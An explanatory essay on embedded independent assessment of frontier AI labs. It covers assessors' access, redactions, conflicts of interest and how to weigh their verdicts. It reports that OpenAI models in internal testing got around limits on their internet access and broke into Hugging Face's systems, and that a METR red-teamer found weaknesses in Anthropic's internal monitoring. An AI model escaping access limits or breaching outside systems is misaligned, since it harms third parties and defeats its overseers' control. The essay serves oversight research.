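Outsiders who test a finished model can miss dangers that arise inside the company. In 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research now does embedded work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound because nobody can inspect a company's internal monitoring through a public website.

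In September 2026 Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, proposed letting independent assessors work inside developers' offices, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. They cite inspections of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers as precedents. Their assessors would do the following:

- Work continuously, and examine at least the monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, the limits on what those agents may do, and the models' alignment.
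- See anything they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse.
- Publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but not criticism, and the assessors would disclose whether the redactions affected their conclusions.
- Take serious unresolved concerns to the board and eventually, as the system matured, to the government.

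Two trials had already shown the value and the limits of the idea. In March one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

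Assessors who get this much access become more dependent on the company, which can choose whom to admit, what to show them, and whether to invite them back. They also learn more trade secrets, which gives the company more legitimate reasons to censor their reports. The table compares four recent arrangements.

| Assessment | What the assessors can see | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review; did neither |
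| METR's November assessments of Anthropic | The internal report and extensive private data | Could redact non-public information, and did |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | A few models, including at least one internal model, and selected tests and records | Approves staff and further access; may request redactions; bars publication of results on internal models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Models during training, testing and internal use, within set limits | Approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to freely |

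METR had much better access in November than in October, but its readers saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which evidence of how a company accelerates its research plausibly could. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered.

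METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to omit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The private evidence also differed in emphasis from Anthropic's public statement. In August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately put the most likely figure just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. The public statement was defensible, but readers were unlikely to guess from it how close the figure was to two.

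OpenAI's assessors have less freedom than its chief executive promised. Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety research group that is not taking part, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. The article also gives OpenAI's response that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but finds that the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

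The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most damaging restriction, because internal models caused the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's board safety committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, but the public will read only about models that OpenAI has already released.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and office space, which removes one conflict of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess. An assessor that meets that standard can still fear losing access. Transluce needs OpenAI's permission for the fuller assessment it hopes to conduct in early 2027.

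Government inspectors can also grow too close to the companies they inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants and, to reduce this risk, limits how long each one stays. AI assessors could rotate too, but rotation works better when the operator cannot remove the inspector.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the more basic objection that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. A financial auditor can compare accounts with agreed rules, but an AI assessor often has to rely on expert judgement. If the evidence stays secret, other experts can't find the errors in that judgement, however honest the assessor is. Some evidence would be too dangerous to publish, but the need for outside checking is still a good reason to make the developer justify each redaction.

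### Combining the verdicts

A reader who has several verdicts on the same developer can combine them as follows:

1. Write down exactly what each assessor concluded and the date it applies to. METR's agreement that misalignment risk was low concerned models from July, and does not cover later ones.
2. Trace each verdict to its evidence, and count the same evidence only once. Brinsa's article and METR's November assessment both rely on METR's look at Anthropic's private data, so they are one piece of evidence.
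3. Note who pays the assessor, who grants it access and who can stop it from publishing.
4. Work out which verdict would suit the assessor, and give more weight to findings that go the other way.

Suppose an assessor that depends on a developer approves 95% of adequate safety reports and 70% of inadequate ones. A reader who starts with a 50% chance that a report is adequate should raise it only to about 58% if the assessor approves. If the assessor criticises the report, the chance that it is inadequate rises to about 86%, so this assessor's criticism is more informative than its approval. The reverse is true of a campaign group that criticises nearly everything.

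There is good reason to doubt that Anthropic's safeguards were strong enough in July to control a dangerously capable model. The best evidence is METR's October review, which was unfavourable even though Anthropic could have blocked it. Anthropic's own report also raised its risk estimate, but METR drew on that report, so the two are not independent. Coxon's resignation adds some separate evidence because he had worked inside the company, though his warning was much less specific. Commentary on any of these adds arguments but no new evidence.

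There is less outside evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. The Hugging Face investigation showed that they had failed at least once, but its six days were too short to show how common such failures were. Transluce's pilot should end in January 2027, but its public report will cover only released models.
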